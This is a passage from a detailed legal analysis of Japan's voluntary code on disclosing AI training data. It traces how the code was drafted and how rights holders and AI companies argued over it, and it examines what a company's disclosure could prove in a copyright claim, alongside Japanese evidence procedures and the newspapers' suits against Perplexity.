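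Japan's Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations prohibits businesses from telling consumers that a product is significantly better than it is, if this could unfairly attract customers. The Consumer Affairs Agency might be able to act against a company that falsely advertised that it had licensed all its training data. The Act would be harder to apply to a false statement about robots.txt on a corporate page that few customers read. A company takes much less risk by honestly explaining why it doesn't follow a principle than by falsely claiming to follow it, so cautious companies may be more inclined to explain.

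A contract could give a published statement more legal force. Watanabe points out that the government's list lets business partners see how a company has responded to the code. A corporate customer could require its AI supplier to guarantee that the statement is accurate. If the statement was false, the customer could claim for breach of contract, but the illustrator could not.

**Public procurement.** The December draft included plans for the government to assess companies' efforts and offer incentives in its programmes. BSA objected that this could affect public contracts, and that using a code without a clear legal basis might conflict with Japan's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. The adopted code contains no clause on assessment or incentives. At the August meeting, Okada Yōsuke still asked the government to ensure that the code did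 not hinder companies in public tenders or stock exchange listing reviews.

The code does not prevent a ministry from asking bidders about their training data. BSA's trade argument seems too strong as a general objection, because the procurement agreement has an exception for measures necessary to protect intellectual property. A ministry could not, however, use that exception to discriminate arbitrarily between countries. Japanese administrative law may impose a stricter limit. Under Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, officials must not treat someone unfavourably for refusing to follow administrative guidance. If an official urged a particular company to accept the code and then excluded it from a tender for refusing, the company could invoke that rule. A ministry would face less legal risk if it published a disclosure requirement for all bidders and could explain why the contract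 needed it.

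## Was disclosure meant to help creators bring claims?

Disclosure was meant to help creators bring claims, but mainly through Principle 2, which covers questions from rights holders who are in legal proceedings or preparing for them. The public outline under Principle 1 has a broader aim, and Principle 3 serves users who want to avoid infringing someone's rights. The drafting record supports this division. It also shows that, before the public saw a draft, the secretariat narrowed what claimants could ask, and that it relied on companies to answer voluntarily.

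### The aims in the text

The study group approved the August text a week before the government adopted the code. The text's notes on Principle 1 describe what the outlines should achieve. As more companies publish them, the information should become more standardised. AI businesses, users and rights holders should understand each other better and be able to make their own informed judgements. The notes do not mention lawsuits.

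Principle 1 still has some connection to claims. It calls for companies to run a contact point so that rights holders can get timely and appropriate relief. A footnote on training logs quotes the government's guidelines for AI businesses, under which companies should consider, among other things, how much logs might matter in proving liability for damages when deciding how long to keep them. The drafters therefore knew that these records could become evidence. But a company only has to disclose whether it keeps logs. In December, Okumura warned that disclosing the logs themselves would be a very heavy burden.

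Under Principle 2, a company should answer promptly and in as much detail as possible, so as not to hinder the requester from realising her rights. The code's typical requester has found AI-generated content that resembles her work, so her claim would probably be about that output, and she would have to show its dependence on her work.

An illustrator who objects only to the training can also use Principle 2, because it does not require her to produce a similar output. But whether Article 30-4 covers the training often depends on the developer's purpose, and she can only ask whether a reference URL was in the data. Principle 2 is therefore much better suited to disputes about outputs than to disputes about the exception.

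Under Principle 3, by contrast, users must promise not to use the answer to file a lawsuit or apply for mediation or other dispute resolution. The principle's notes are about whether people can keep using what they have generated.

The August text also adds a clause under which the code does not limit any other legal procedure. In the clause's example, someone leaks infringing material on social media, and the victim uses a different law to get the poster's identity from the platform and then claims damages. The drafters added that such claims help protect intellectual property. They evidently did not oppose litigation, but the defendant in their example is the person who posted the material rather than an AI company.

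### The first draft offered claimants more

On 12 December 2025, the secretariat gave the study group its first draft, which covered AI in general, not only generative AI. Under Principle 2 of that draft, a claimant could ask for details of anything in the outline and for the company's opinion on her request. An illustrator who found her fox in an image service's output could have asked how the developer trained the model, where the data came from and which crawlers collected it.

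Two weeks later, under the draft for public comment, she could ask only whether a reference URL was in the data or, if the provider could not answer, who had developed the model. This was probably the biggest loss for claimants in the drafting process, because details of the training might have helped show the developer's purpose, and so whether Article 30-4 applied.

Several members had raised problems with the first version, according to the December minutes. Okada Jun pointed out that companies following it would be promising in advance to give details to anyone who was suing them or about to. A company normally decides what to disclose to an opponent, and when, as part of its litigation strategy. Nakahara expected people to use the principle when claiming damages from an AI business. Nakahara asked how it would fit with the civil procedure rules on evidence, and whether a company could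 refuse simply because the requester was its opponent.

Okumura wanted the code to allow refusal in all such cases, because otherwise a start-up without legal staff might disclose incomplete information and confuse the dispute further. The secretariat did not go that far and left the decision to each company.

The ban on using Principle 3 answers in litigation also dates from these two weeks. In the first draft, users did not have to make any pledge. Okada Jun noticed that rights holders could therefore avoid the conditions in Principle 2 by asking as users. Okumura agreed and thought the two principles should have equivalent conditions. The draft for public comment added the pledge, apparently to close this loophole and probably not to discourage claims as such.

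A change to the draft also favoured claimants. The first version suggested that companies could limit each request to five items and each person to one request a week. Okada Jun objected that a rights holder might have a serious problem with far more than five works, and Tamura, another member, also doubted that the code should specify numbers. The secretariat removed the numbers, which should help a publisher or record company with a large catalogue.

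At the same meeting, the head of the secretariat explained that the code was meant to bring creators and AI businesses into contact as a first step towards working together, and that companies that disclosed information could earn trust and customers. The official considered it unacceptable to do nothing, because comments on the government's earlier AI guidelines had shown great concern about copyright infringement. The official did not present the code as a way to help creators win lawsuits.

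Okumura put users first. Disney and OpenAI had just announced a licensing deal, which Okumura thought mattered because it let people make videos with Disney characters without worrying that Disney would sue them.

### Who wanted to keep Principles 2 and 3?

The secretariat had not yet decided how to treat the two principles when it opened the consultation. The draft ended with a list of questions still under consideration, and this was one of them.

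The secretariat's summary of the 2,161 comments condenses selected opinions without counting how many people held each one, so it shows the range of views but not which were most common.

One respondent called Principle 2 an important way for rights holders to check whether a developer might have used their content and, if necessary, seek a remedy. Another stressed that rights holders needed the information before starting legal proceedings. A third proposed that performers should be able to get a yes or no through an independent body without litigation. However, one respondent thought Principle 1 was enough for transparency and dialogue, and another doubted that companies would volunteer information that could be used against them.

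At least one respondent asked whether the pledge in Principle 3 would require people to refrain from suing even if an answer revealed that the developer had used pirated or leaked material. The respondent wanted the government to delete the pledge.

The study group then heard from industry bodies on 21 and 23 April 2026. Rights holders' organisations generally thought both principles would help with enforcement. According to the minutes of 23 April, three publishers' associations said that the principles would help to establish infringement and should stay. They rejected the argument that the lack of serious disputes in Japan made the principles unnecessary. In their view, there were few disputes because lawsuits cost individual creators too much, and many had given up.

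The commercial broadcasters broadly supported both principles. They said a rights holder deciding whether to sue needs to know if a developer trained on its content. IFPI, the international record industry federation, also supported the principles but wanted much stronger versions. It asked for rights holders to be able to get complete records of the training data, and for the government to ban fees and limits on the number of requests. It also wanted to delete the condition that a company has to check only information it can easily access.

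The newspaper association and CODA, the anti-piracy body, focused on what a claimant could ask. According to the minutes of 21 April, the newspapers wanted claimants to be able to ask about particular content as well as URLs, and wanted "preparing" for legal proceedings to include considering whether to bring them. CODA argued that a URL should serve only to identify the work, and that the company should then check whether its data included any video containing that work. This would matter a great deal for an anime series uploaded to hundreds of addresses, most of them unknown to its producer.

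CODA's representative compared its position against American AI developers to that of a Little League team playing a Major League one. The comparison helps explain why creators' groups wanted even a voluntary code, since the government might have more influence over these companies than the groups did.

BSA, the software industry group, wanted both principles deleted. In its January filing, it argued that copyright is a private right and that the government should not give one side an advantage by pressing developers to disclose confidential information. Principle 2 helps claimants more than companies. But the developer usually has information that the creator cannot get, so doing nothing would favour the developer. A company can also benefit from answering if it can truthfully report that the URL was not in its data.

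BSA's security argument was stronger. Security companies train web filters on large numbers of URLs, including those of malicious sites. A criminal could ask whether his site's address was in the data, and move the site if told that it was. The August text addresses this example by adding safety and security to the grounds for withholding information.

JEITA, the electronics industry body, also rejected both principles. It argued that courts can already infer dependence when two works are very similar, so the extra information was not worth the cost. JIPA, the intellectual property association, was less firmly opposed. It doubted that companies would have any incentive to answer under Principle 2, and suggested limiting Principle 3 to protecting users and considering merging the two principles.

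ABEJA, presenting the views of eleven start-ups, asked why copyright owners should get a special way to obtain evidence when people with claims about their life or health did not. It also thought Principle 3 was pointless, because a user who notices that a generated picture resembles someone's work can choose not to use it. That option doesn't help a designer who receives a complaint after she has published her poster, but ABEJA thought existing legal procedures could deal with her case.

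### What members made of the hearings

In the discussion on 23 April, Tamura considered Principle 3 unnecessary because Japanese courts tend to infer dependence from similarity, leaving the accused person to show that they created their own work independently. He thought Principle 2 was more useful, since evidence that the developer had access to the claimant's work would strengthen the inference, and that the panel could adjust it to make answering easier.

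Tamura therefore asked how precisely companies could answer. For instance, they might confirm only a website's main domain rather than a particular page, or say that they had collected nothing after a certain date. ABEJA replied that companies could give such answers, leaving aside the protection of know-how. Answering about individual pages would be much harder, because common crawlers do not automatically log every page they download, and developers later discard much of what they collect.

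ABEJA's concession weakens the claim that complying with Principle 2 was technically impossible, because the code's typical request was already about a domain. JEITA, however, maintained that both principles would be too burdensome whatever the level of detail.

ABEJA was more worried about deciding who was entitled to an answer. Many start-ups have nobody with legal training who could judge whether a requester owns the copyright. Tamura suggested start-ups could do a rough check and refuse only requesters who were very unlikely to own the copyright. ABEJA thought a conscientious company would still have to ask for evidence, and might have to choose between rival claimants.

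Ueno raised a different problem. As he understood Principle 2, someone accused of infringement could not use it because it is for people enforcing their own rights. ABEJA agreed. Deleting Principle 3 would therefore have left the designer unable to request an answer under the code, even though she might need one to assess the illustrator's complaint.

### Which changes helped or hurt claimants?

The secretariat kept both principles, but changed the text around them. The table compares the draft for public comment with the August text:

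| Change | Effect on people bringing claims |
|---|---|
| References to the EU AI Act removed | None directly |
| Fewer companies covered | Some loss, though many of the excluded systems are unlikely to infringe |
| Non-binding status stated expressly | Little, because the draft was already voluntary |
| Exception for trade secrets and security restated under every principle | Probably a loss, because it makes refusal easier to justify |
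| "Technically impossible" accepted as an explanation | A loss |
| Questions about whether a company crawled the work itself excluded | A loss, especially for owners of widely copied works |
| Principle 2 limited to claims about films, music, manga and similar content | Little for most creators |
| Possible government incentives for companies removed | Some loss, because companies have less reason to accept the code |
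| Open-source exception deleted | A gain |
| RAG data added to the outline | A gain, particularly for news publishers |
| "Other legal proceedings" removed from the Principle 3 pledge | A small gain for users defending themselves |

The new explanation of technical impossibility probably hurts claimants most. A company has to give the necessary grounds, and the secretariat does not accept cost alone as a reason, but nobody checks whether the grounds are true. BSA complained in its August filing that the code did not make clear what the necessary grounds were. That uncertainty could hurt claimants too by making a weak explanation harder to challenge.

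The August text protects less of companies' information than the December draft did. Under the draft, the code did not compel companies to disclose any information belonging to them, "including but not limited to" trade secrets. The August text protects only trade secrets and information about safety and security, but it repeats this exception in each principle, so a company can easily point to it when refusing to disclose. The Recording Industry Association of Japan had feared that companies would decide for themselves what counted as a trade secret, and the August text does not provide for anyone to review those decisions.

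The footnotes on crawled works went directly against the newspapers' and CODA's requests. The December draft already provided only for questions about URLs and similar information, but rights holders could still hope for a generous interpretation until the footnotes ruled it out.

Deleting the open-source exception was the clearest gain. Under the December draft, a company that used open-source software and had difficulty answering could name the software and give details of its licence instead. One respondent pointed out that a company could take an open-source model, train it further on its own data, and use the exception to avoid questions about that data. The games studio did this kind of fine-tuning with the illustrator's drawings.

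The revisions narrowed the Principle 3 pledge, but the secretariat did not mention this when presenting them in August. The December version required users to promise not to use the answer in a lawsuit, mediation, alternative dispute resolution or "other legal proceedings". The August version covers only filing a lawsuit or applying for mediation or alternative dispute resolution. This strengthens the argument that a designer may use the answer to defend herself.

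The government rejected the calls to delete Principle 2, but made it easier for companies not to answer requests. BSA still wanted both principles deleted. In August it added that companies might have to deal with requests before anyone had checked whether the requester was entitled to sue.

### Would a likely defendant answer?

Okada Jun had doubted since December that an AI business would voluntarily help someone who was about to sue it, and he raised the point again on 18 August. According to the August minutes, secretariat officials replied that in some cases the defendant would be someone other than the AI business. They also said they had seen foreign lawsuits in which companies disclosed information without going through discovery, the procedure for making parties hand over evidence before trial, and that they hoped for similarly constructive responses in Japan.

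The reply does little to answer Okada's doubt about the case where the illustrator sues the image service itself. The officials did not name the foreign lawsuits. A company that could face a discovery order may also disclose early to avoid one, whereas refusing a request under the code carries no penalty.

The secretariat added that Principles 2 and 3 were intended to work outside court procedures, with the parties dealing with each other constructively and on their own initiative. Principle 2 is open only to people who are in legal proceedings or preparing for them, but the company still gives its answer outside court procedures. That doesn't restrict where the claimant may use the answer. If the illustrator states that she wants it as evidence in a lawsuit, she can use it for that purpose. She can also use it to negotiate a settlement or to decide that her case is too weak.

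The officials accepted that they would have to consider legislation if voluntary answers proved inadequate. Some rights holders had already asked for this in April. The newspaper association wanted the government to consider a law quickly if companies, particularly large foreign ones, ignored the code and did not improve. The Recording Industry Association of Japan also saw legal duties as an option if the code proved ineffective.

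The final August text leaves room for such a step. The December draft provided only for revising the code, based on companies' responses and international developments. The August text adds the code's practical effectiveness to the matters for review and allows "appropriate" action, including but not limited to revision.

Okada asked the secretariat to check frequently how the code was working. That will be difficult for Principle 2, because most requests and refusals will be private. The code asks companies to keep records of how they respond to rights holders but does not ask them to report refusals to the secretariat, so officials will have to ask claimants or companies whether requests are being answered.

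## What could a creator prove with a company's answer?

A "yes" under Principle 2 would be good evidence that an output depended on a creator's work. It would help her much less with a claim about the training, because Article 30-4 normally permits the copying even if the company admits to it.

### What does each claim require?

Suppose the illustrator finds a picture from a public image service that looks very like her fox. She could claim that the company infringed her copyright by copying her fox for training, or that somebody infringed it by generating or publishing the new picture. This is how an answer about her website would affect each element:

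| Element | "Yes" | "No" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims: she owns the copyright | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training: the company copied her picture | Helps, but may show only that it collected something from her site | Hurts, but a copy could have come from elsewhere | No direct help |
| Training: the company had an enjoyment purpose | Hardly helps | No help | No help |
| Training: the proviso applies | May help if she sells her pictures as data | No help | No help |
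| Output: it is similar to her picture | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Output: it depends on her picture | Helps a great deal | Hurts, especially if the similarity is not very close | No direct help |
| Output: the defendant is responsible for it | Helps slightly against the company | Hurts slightly against the company | No direct help |
| Damages: the defendant acted intentionally or negligently | Little help by itself | Little effect | Little help by itself |

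In a claim over training, the company generally has to show that its purpose fell within Article 30-4. A company that answers "yes" must therefore explain why it made the copy, which is easy if it trained a general-purpose model on a broad crawl.

A "yes" would prove more if courts adopted a wider reading of the proviso. Tamura (2025), the study group member, argues in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* that a developer should lose the exception if it trains on pages that were off limits to its crawler under robots.txt. He reasons that robots.txt is already a standard, so obeying it doesn't hinder large-scale analysis. On his reading, the illustrator could largely prove her case by showing that she had blocked the crawler and the company had collected her pages anyway. But the subcommittee's main view also requires a likely sale of the data, and no answer from the company could prove that.

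A company's refusal to answer proves very little. Companies may decline under the code for several reasons, so a judge could not safely infer that the company was hiding something.

Sending the request may still help her. Under the General Understanding, a company is more likely to be responsible for infringing outputs if it knows that its system is likely to produce lookalikes and does nothing about it. If she sends the new picture with her request, the company can't later say it was unaware of the problem. One picture would not show that lookalikes were likely, but her request would count against the company if more foxes appeared and it still did nothing.

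### When can a court presume dependence?

When people make pictures without AI, courts usually infer dependence on an earlier work from whether the maker had a chance to see it and how closely the two works match. This inference is harder when a user types a prompt and a model generates the picture. In *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性*, the law professor Aichi attributes the difficulty to the AI's internal processing being a black box.

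The General Understanding distinguishes three situations:

- **The user knew the work.** If the user knew the fox and got the AI to reproduce its expression, the output depends on it. Uploading the fox or typing its title would be typical evidence. The illustrator can also rely on the user's access to her picture and a high degree of similarity.
- **The user did not know the work, but the model trained on it.** The subcommittee treats the training as access. A court would normally presume dependence, so the user may infringe without ever having seen the fox.
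- **The user did not know the work and the model did not train on it.** The resemblance is a coincidence, and there is no infringement however close it is.

An answer under Principle 2 can therefore decide the case when the user had never seen the fox, because it helps distinguish the second situation from the third.

The accused can rebut the presumption in two ways. They can show that the fox was not in the training data, which counts against dependence even when the pictures are very similar. They can also show that the system has technical safeguards that keep it from outputting the expression in its training data, such as an output filter or a design that makes such outputs impossible. A footnote records one opinion that safeguards should not rule out dependence and should only help the user show that they were not negligent.

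The defence based on safeguards looks hard to use, because it matters only once the system has produced something similar to the fox, and that output is itself evidence that the safeguards failed. Ueno says further study is needed to determine when this defence could succeed.

Not everyone has accepted that training on a work should be enough to establish that a model's output depends on it. According to one view in a 2017 government report that Ueno quotes, a model that has broken a work down into abstract parameters uses only the work's ideas, so its outputs do not depend on the work. The report also recorded a concern that if access alone were enough, people could no longer defend themselves by showing independent creation. Okumura would ask whether the trained model retains the work's expression or only its ideas.

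Tamura would find dependence whenever a model trained on a work produces similar creative expression, even if the model had turned the work into parameters. He wants the law to be generous towards training but to protect owners when infringing outputs appear. Under his approach, a "yes" from the company would help the illustrator a great deal. Under Okumura's test, she would also need to know what the model had retained, which Principle 2 does not let her ask.

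### Does close similarity make disclosure unnecessary?

JEITA, the electronics industry body, thinks disclosure would add little because courts can already infer dependence from close similarity. According to the minutes of 23 April, it added that an accused business would have to produce some data anyway to rebut the inference. It accepted that evidence of access might strengthen the inference, as Tamura had suggested, but doubted that this justified the burden on companies.

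JEITA's argument is convincing for near copies. If the new picture has the same face, the same torn scarf and the same mistake in the fox's left paw, coincidence is implausible, and a statement that the company crawled the illustrator's site would add little.

Now suppose her fox is a simple logo made of six curved shapes. The new logo may share enough of her creative expression to count as similar, but another designer could plausibly have created it independently. Here the company's "yes" could decide the case. Disclosure is therefore most useful when two works are similar, but not so similar that the resemblance alone shows copying. However, simple works contain less creative expression, so she may fail to establish similarity at all.

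JEITA's argument is also weaker when the defendant is a user. An advertising agency that bought access to an image service does not have the training data and may need the developer's help to rebut the inference. A reliable "no" could also help the developer by persuading the illustrator to drop a weak claim.

Three publishers' associations took nearly the opposite view at the same hearing. They said dependence was especially hard to prove with AI and wanted courts to infer it more readily. This would help creators even if companies disclosed nothing, but it would also increase the risk for users who had never seen the earlier work.

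For the training claim, a near copy can be better evidence of copying than a "yes" about a whole website. The "yes" shows only that the company collected something from the site. If a neutral prompt produces a near copy of the fox, the fox itself probably reached the model somehow.

### An illustrator with 300 pictures

Suppose the illustrator has 300 pictures on her own site, and other people have reposted 60 copies of her pictures at addresses she does not know. An advertising agency uses the image service to make a poster that nearly copies her picture of a fox. The agency says it typed only "a fox in the snow wearing a scarf".

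She sends the company the address of the fox's page and a copy of the poster. She says she is preparing to sue the agency, and possibly the company, and wants to use the answer in either lawsuit. She should mention both because she has to pledge to use the answer only for purposes she has stated. She could also ask about the reposts, but she would first have to find their addresses, perhaps with a reverse image search.

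The company might give any of these answers:

- **"That page was in our training data."** This is the best answer for her. Together with the near copy, it should be enough to establish dependence against the agency. It is also strong evidence that the company copied the fox.
- **"We crawled your domain."** This shows that the company collected material from her site, but not that it saved all 300 pictures or used the fox. Developers often discard much of what they download, perhaps half in ABEJA's example. If the company had saved all 300 and kept a random half, there would be an even chance that the fox survived by this route. The near copy makes it much more likely that the fox reached the model by some route.
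- **"We did not collect anything from your domain."** This makes it unlikely that the company got the fox from her site, but says nothing about the reposts.
- **"We cannot check", or "We will not answer".** She still has the near copy and the inference from similarity.
- **"We use another company's model."** She gets the developer's name and has to send a new request.

A company's "no" can be weak evidence that it didn't train on a picture many people have shared. It could truthfully say that it had never visited her site even though its model had trained on a copy of her fox from elsewhere. Suppose four of the 60 reposts show the fox, and each had an independent one-in-two chance of ending up in the training data. The chance that at least one did is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. These numbers are invented, and real copies would not be independent, because a filter that rejects one would often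 reject the others.

A company that collects both her original and a repost may keep only the repost when it removes duplicates. It would then have crawled her domain but trained on a copy from somewhere else. This makes little difference to whether the company copied her work, since copying the repost also copies her fox. It could matter under the proviso, though, because her robots.txt file covers only her own site.

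Even the best answer leaves much of the training claim unproven. It doesn't show an enjoyment purpose, because it doesn't cover how the company trained the model or what it wanted the model to produce. One near copy would not normally show that purpose either. If she does not sell her pictures as data, the proviso is no easier to establish. If the answer covers only what the company crawled, she also has to show that the fox picture remained after filtering.

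She might also want to know what the agency typed. If the agency uploaded her fox and asked for a variation, it knew the work, and she would not need the training data to prove dependence. But Principle 2 of the code does not let her ask for users' prompts, so she would need the agency's cooperation or a court procedure to get them.

The illustrator therefore has a good case over the poster but a poor one over the training. Even if the company refuses to answer, her case over the poster is still fairly good, because the poster is so similar to her work.

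### Getting evidence through legal procedures

The code itself points to two alternatives, as the Cabinet Office translation shows: inquiries between the parties under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, and applications for document production orders under Article 221. One respondent in the Cabinet Office's consultation summary thought existing procedures were sufficient, and added pre-suit inquiries and bar association inquiries to the list. They differ a good deal in strength:

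| Procedure | Who can use it, and against whom? | What does it require? | What does refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-suit inquiry (Code of Civil Procedure, Article 132-2) | Someone who has given a likely defendant written notice of a lawsuit, within four months of the notice | Written answers on matters clearly needed to prepare the case; trade secrets are excluded | No penalty |
| Inquiry during a lawsuit (Article 163) | Either party, against the other | Written answers, unless the question would take unreasonable time or expense or falls under another exclusion | No penalty |
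| Bar association inquiry (Attorney Act, Article 23-2) | A lawyer handling a case, through the bar association, against a public body or private organisation | A report on the matters asked about, unless there is good reason not to give one | No penalty |
| Document production order (Code of Civil Procedure, Articles 220 to 225) | A party to a lawsuit, against the other party or an outsider | Production of the documents the court specifies | The court may accept the applicant's account against a party; an outsider may have to pay up to ¥200,000 |
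| Court request to send documents (Article 226) | A party to a lawsuit, through the court, against whoever holds the documents | Voluntary delivery | No penalty |
| Production order in a copyright case (Copyright Act, Article 114-3) | A party to an infringement lawsuit, against the other party | Documents needed to prove infringement or calculate damages, unless there is good reason to withhold them | The court may accept the applicant's account |

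The inquiries are not much stronger than Principle 2. A company can decline a pre-suit inquiry if it considers its list of crawled sites a trade secret. A bar association inquiry can reach a company that the illustrator does not plan to sue, but the Supreme Court held in 2016 that an organisation that refuses to answer is not liable to the bar association for damages. A company with no office in Japan may not reply.

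**Production orders.** A party that defies a production order can lose the case as a result. The court may accept the illustrator's account of what the document contains. If she could not reasonably describe the contents or prove the point another way, the court may even accept the fact she wanted to prove with it. The court can do the same if the company had a duty to produce the document and destroyed it to keep her from using it. A request under Principle 2 might help her, because it would make it harder for the company to say that it deleted its logs without knowing about the dispute.

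The consequences of the image company's refusal depend on whom she sues. If she sues only the agency, the image company is a third party, so she cannot use the Copyright Act's production order against it, and a ¥200,000 penalty would matter little to a large AI company. If she sues the image company itself, its refusal could establish an element of her claim.

To apply for an order to produce a document, a creator has to identify the document and explain what it would prove. This is difficult if she doesn't know what records the company keeps, although Article 222 lets the court ask the holder to help identify the document. The code could also help her identify it. If the company's outline gives its crawler's name and dates of operation, and the company says it crawled her domain, she can ask for that crawler's log of her site for that period. A judge is more likely to grant this than a request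 for everything about the training data.

The application can still fail because the general rules protect certain technical secrets and documents that an organisation made only for its own use. The court can also refuse evidence that it considers unnecessary, and the General Understanding notes that close similarity may establish dependence without disclosure of the data. A near copy could therefore make it harder for her to get the training records. If she fears that the company will delete those records before she can sue, she can ask a court to preserve evidence under Article 234.

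Courts can protect confidential information better than the code does, since Principle 2 gives the company only the requester's pledge. A judge can inspect a document privately before deciding whether the company must produce it. In a copyright case, the court can also order the people who see a trade secret not to disclose it or use it for anything except the lawsuit, with criminal penalties for disobedience.

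Under Article 114-2 of the Copyright Act, a defendant that denies the copyright owner's description of the infringing material generally has to explain what it did. A company sued by a creator might therefore have to describe the copies in its dataset, unless it has a good reason not to.

Creators and accused users can both use these procedures. The General Understanding mentions production orders and requests for documents mainly as a way for an accused user to get evidence from the developer. The agency could use them to try to show that the fox was not in the training data.

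### Does the code ask for more than procedure law?

ABEJA said it does and questioned the basis for it. According to the April minutes, the company argued that one side holds most of the evidence in many kinds of dispute, and doubted that AI disputes were fundamentally different. It also thought judges and bar associations were better able than a small company to decide who deserved an answer.

ABEJA is right that the code goes further than the pre-suit inquiry in some respects. Under Principle 2, the illustrator does not need a lawyer or formal notice of a lawsuit. The pre-suit inquiry excludes trade secrets, but under the code, a company should consider her request sincerely and discuss it with her even if the answer might reveal one.

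In other respects, the code requires much less than a court's production order. A creator can ask only about an address or who developed the model, and the company only has to check information it can easily access. A production order could cover crawl logs, training instructions and internal messages about what the developer wanted the model to produce, which are the documents most likely to show an enjoyment purpose. The code also has no equivalent of the adverse findings a court can make against a party that defies an order. ABEJA's objection would be much stronger if the code were binding.

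Creators also need something earlier than a court order, which is available only after they have sued and so isn't much help to an illustrator deciding whether to pay a lawyer. One respondent to the consultation thought answers about particular URLs or domains would reduce the imbalance of information and make remedies more effective.

ABEJA's concern about deciding who deserves an answer is reasonable, but the harm from a mistake should usually be small. If a company answers someone who turns out not to own the fox, that person learns whether a public website was in its data. The risk is greater with a security company's list of malicious sites, but the code lets companies withhold such information.

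### What could she win?

The remedies depend on whether she sues the user or the company. ABEJA compared generative AI to a photocopier and argued that the user who asks for an existing character is to blame, rather than the manufacturer. The comparison is fair for a user who uploads a picture of the fox, but much less persuasive if the agency typed only a general description, because a photocopier copies only what the user puts on the glass.

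Tamura reports that another scholar, Yokoyama Hisayoshi, thinks the infringer should be whoever's act mainly caused the dependence. If the poster depends on the fox only because the company trained on it, his view points towards the company, and a "yes" would help to show that. But Yokoyama would find it difficult to treat a developer as the infringer if another company ran the image service. The General Understanding starts from the user and considers the company's responsibility in light of all the circumstances.

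**Injunctions.** If the poster infringes, she can ask a court to stop the agency from using it and to order existing copies destroyed. She doesn't have to show that the agency was at fault. If the company is also responsible, the court could order it to prevent further infringement, for example by refusing certain prompts or blocking outputs similar to the fox. The General Understanding records one opinion that such measures could be difficult to define precisely enough for a lawsuit.

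The agency owes damages only if it acted intentionally or negligently. If it had never seen the creator's fox and had no reason to suspect a problem, it might still have to pay her a reasonable licence fee under the law of unjust enrichment. Courts can assess fault separately for each act, so an agency that generated the poster innocently would have a much weaker defence for any copies it printed after receiving her letter.

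If she succeeds on the training claim, she could ask for at least the equivalent of a licence fee, which may be small for one picture in an enormous dataset. To claim for all 300 pictures, she would have to show how many the company copied, which she could not learn from an answer about her domain. Criminal penalties for infringement require intent.

A court could order the company to remove the fox picture from a dataset it is likely to reuse, either after unlawful training or if the company is responsible for an infringing output. The order would also have to cover reposts, or the company could collect the same picture from another address and train on it again.

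Article 112(2) of the Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of things that constitute an infringement, things made by infringement, and equipment used exclusively for infringement. In the subcommittee's view, an ordinary trained model is usually none of these. It normally doesn't count as such equipment because it can also produce pictures that resemble none of its training data.

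Even if a court treated the model as a copy of the fox, she could not have it destroyed if an exception covered that copying. The subcommittee also did not expect courts to order a developer to remove one work's influence from a trained model, because retraining without that work could cost as much as the original training.

To have the model destroyed, the creator would need more evidence than one poster. She would need to show, through repeated tests with neutral prompts, that the fox appears with high probability.

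## Do creators need disclosure in order to sue?

Few people in Japan have sued over AI and copyright, and the organisations at the study group's April 2026 hearings disagreed about why. Three publishers' associations blamed the cost, while the commercial broadcasters wanted to know, before deciding whether to sue, if a developer had trained on their programmes. ABEJA, speaking for eleven start-ups, doubted that anyone needs this information to sue. It pointed out that copyright owners around the world were already suing without disclosure of the training data, according to the minutes of 23 April.

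The publishers' explanation gives only limited support to disclosure. A company's answer about whether it crawled a website might save an illustrator some of the cost of investigating, or stop her from paying for a hopeless case, but it wouldn't reduce what a lawyer charges for a trial, so most of the expense would remain.

ABEJA and the broadcasters were also talking about different decisions. A copyright owner can file a suit on reasonable suspicion, but whether the suit is worth the money depends on what she can prove later. The broadcasters wanted to know that before suing.

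The newspaper association linked the shortage of cases more directly to missing information. In its slides for the 21 April hearing, it said that rights holders can collect only limited evidence, and that AI systems produce content too quickly and in too large a volume for suits over individual infringements to fully solve the problem. It also said that owners find it harder to gather evidence and block crawlers when companies don't publish the crawlers' names. Yet three of Japan's largest newspapers had sued an AI company months before the hearing, without the help of a disclosure code.

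### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Perplexity calls its AI search service an answer engine, because it summarises web pages instead of just listing them.

Three companies in the Yomiuri Shimbun group sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court in August 2025. It was the first such suit by a major Japanese media company, according to Yomiuri's own report, which The Star republished as *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued jointly in the same court less than three weeks later. *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* (Ota and Sasaki, 2025), by two lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, compares the claims based on public statements. The table adds details from the Yomiuri report and from MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025).

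| | Yomiuri | Nikkei and Asahi |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 7 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Damages sought | About ¥2.17 billion | ¥2.2 billion each |
| Period of alleged copying | February to June 2025 | Since at least June 2024 |
| Alleged acts | Copying 119,467 articles and sending users answers with similar content | Copying and storing articles despite robots.txt, and repeatedly showing their content to users |
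| Copyright claims | Reproduction and public transmission | Reproduction, adaptation and public transmission |
| Other claims | Lost advertising income | Unfair competition, because answers with wrong information named the papers as sources |

All three newspapers also want the court to order Perplexity to stop.

Yomiuri's exact article count came from an analysis of its own server logs, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in *Japan's largest newspaper, Yomiuri Shimbun, sues AI startup Perplexity for copyright violations* (Currier, 2025). A server log records each request for a page, usually with the time, the visitor's internet address and the name the visiting program gives, so a publisher that can recognise a crawler can count the pages it took.

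Yomiuri also used the count to calculate most of its damages claim. It multiplied the number of articles by ¥16,500, an amount based on its normal licence fee, to get about ¥1.97 billion. It said the total might rise after further investigation, so it evidently didn't think the logs were complete.

A log shows that a program fetched an article, but not what its operator did next. Perplexity's answers give some evidence of that. According to Ota and Sasaki, the answers that Nikkei and Asahi complain about displayed the newspapers' names and article titles as sources, so a lawyer could compare an answer with the original. Some of the content came from articles that Nikkei provides only to paying members, or that Asahi had supplied to business partners. If a crawler had collected an Asahi article from a partner's website, Asahi's log would not show the visit, but an answer repeating the article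 could still show that it had been collected.

An outsider can see much less evidence of training. A developer may crawl a page this year and use it to train a model next year, and the finished model normally produces text or pictures without naming a source. The newspapers' evidence therefore supports ABEJA's argument about a service that looks up articles and cites them, but offers much less support for it when the claim is about training a model.

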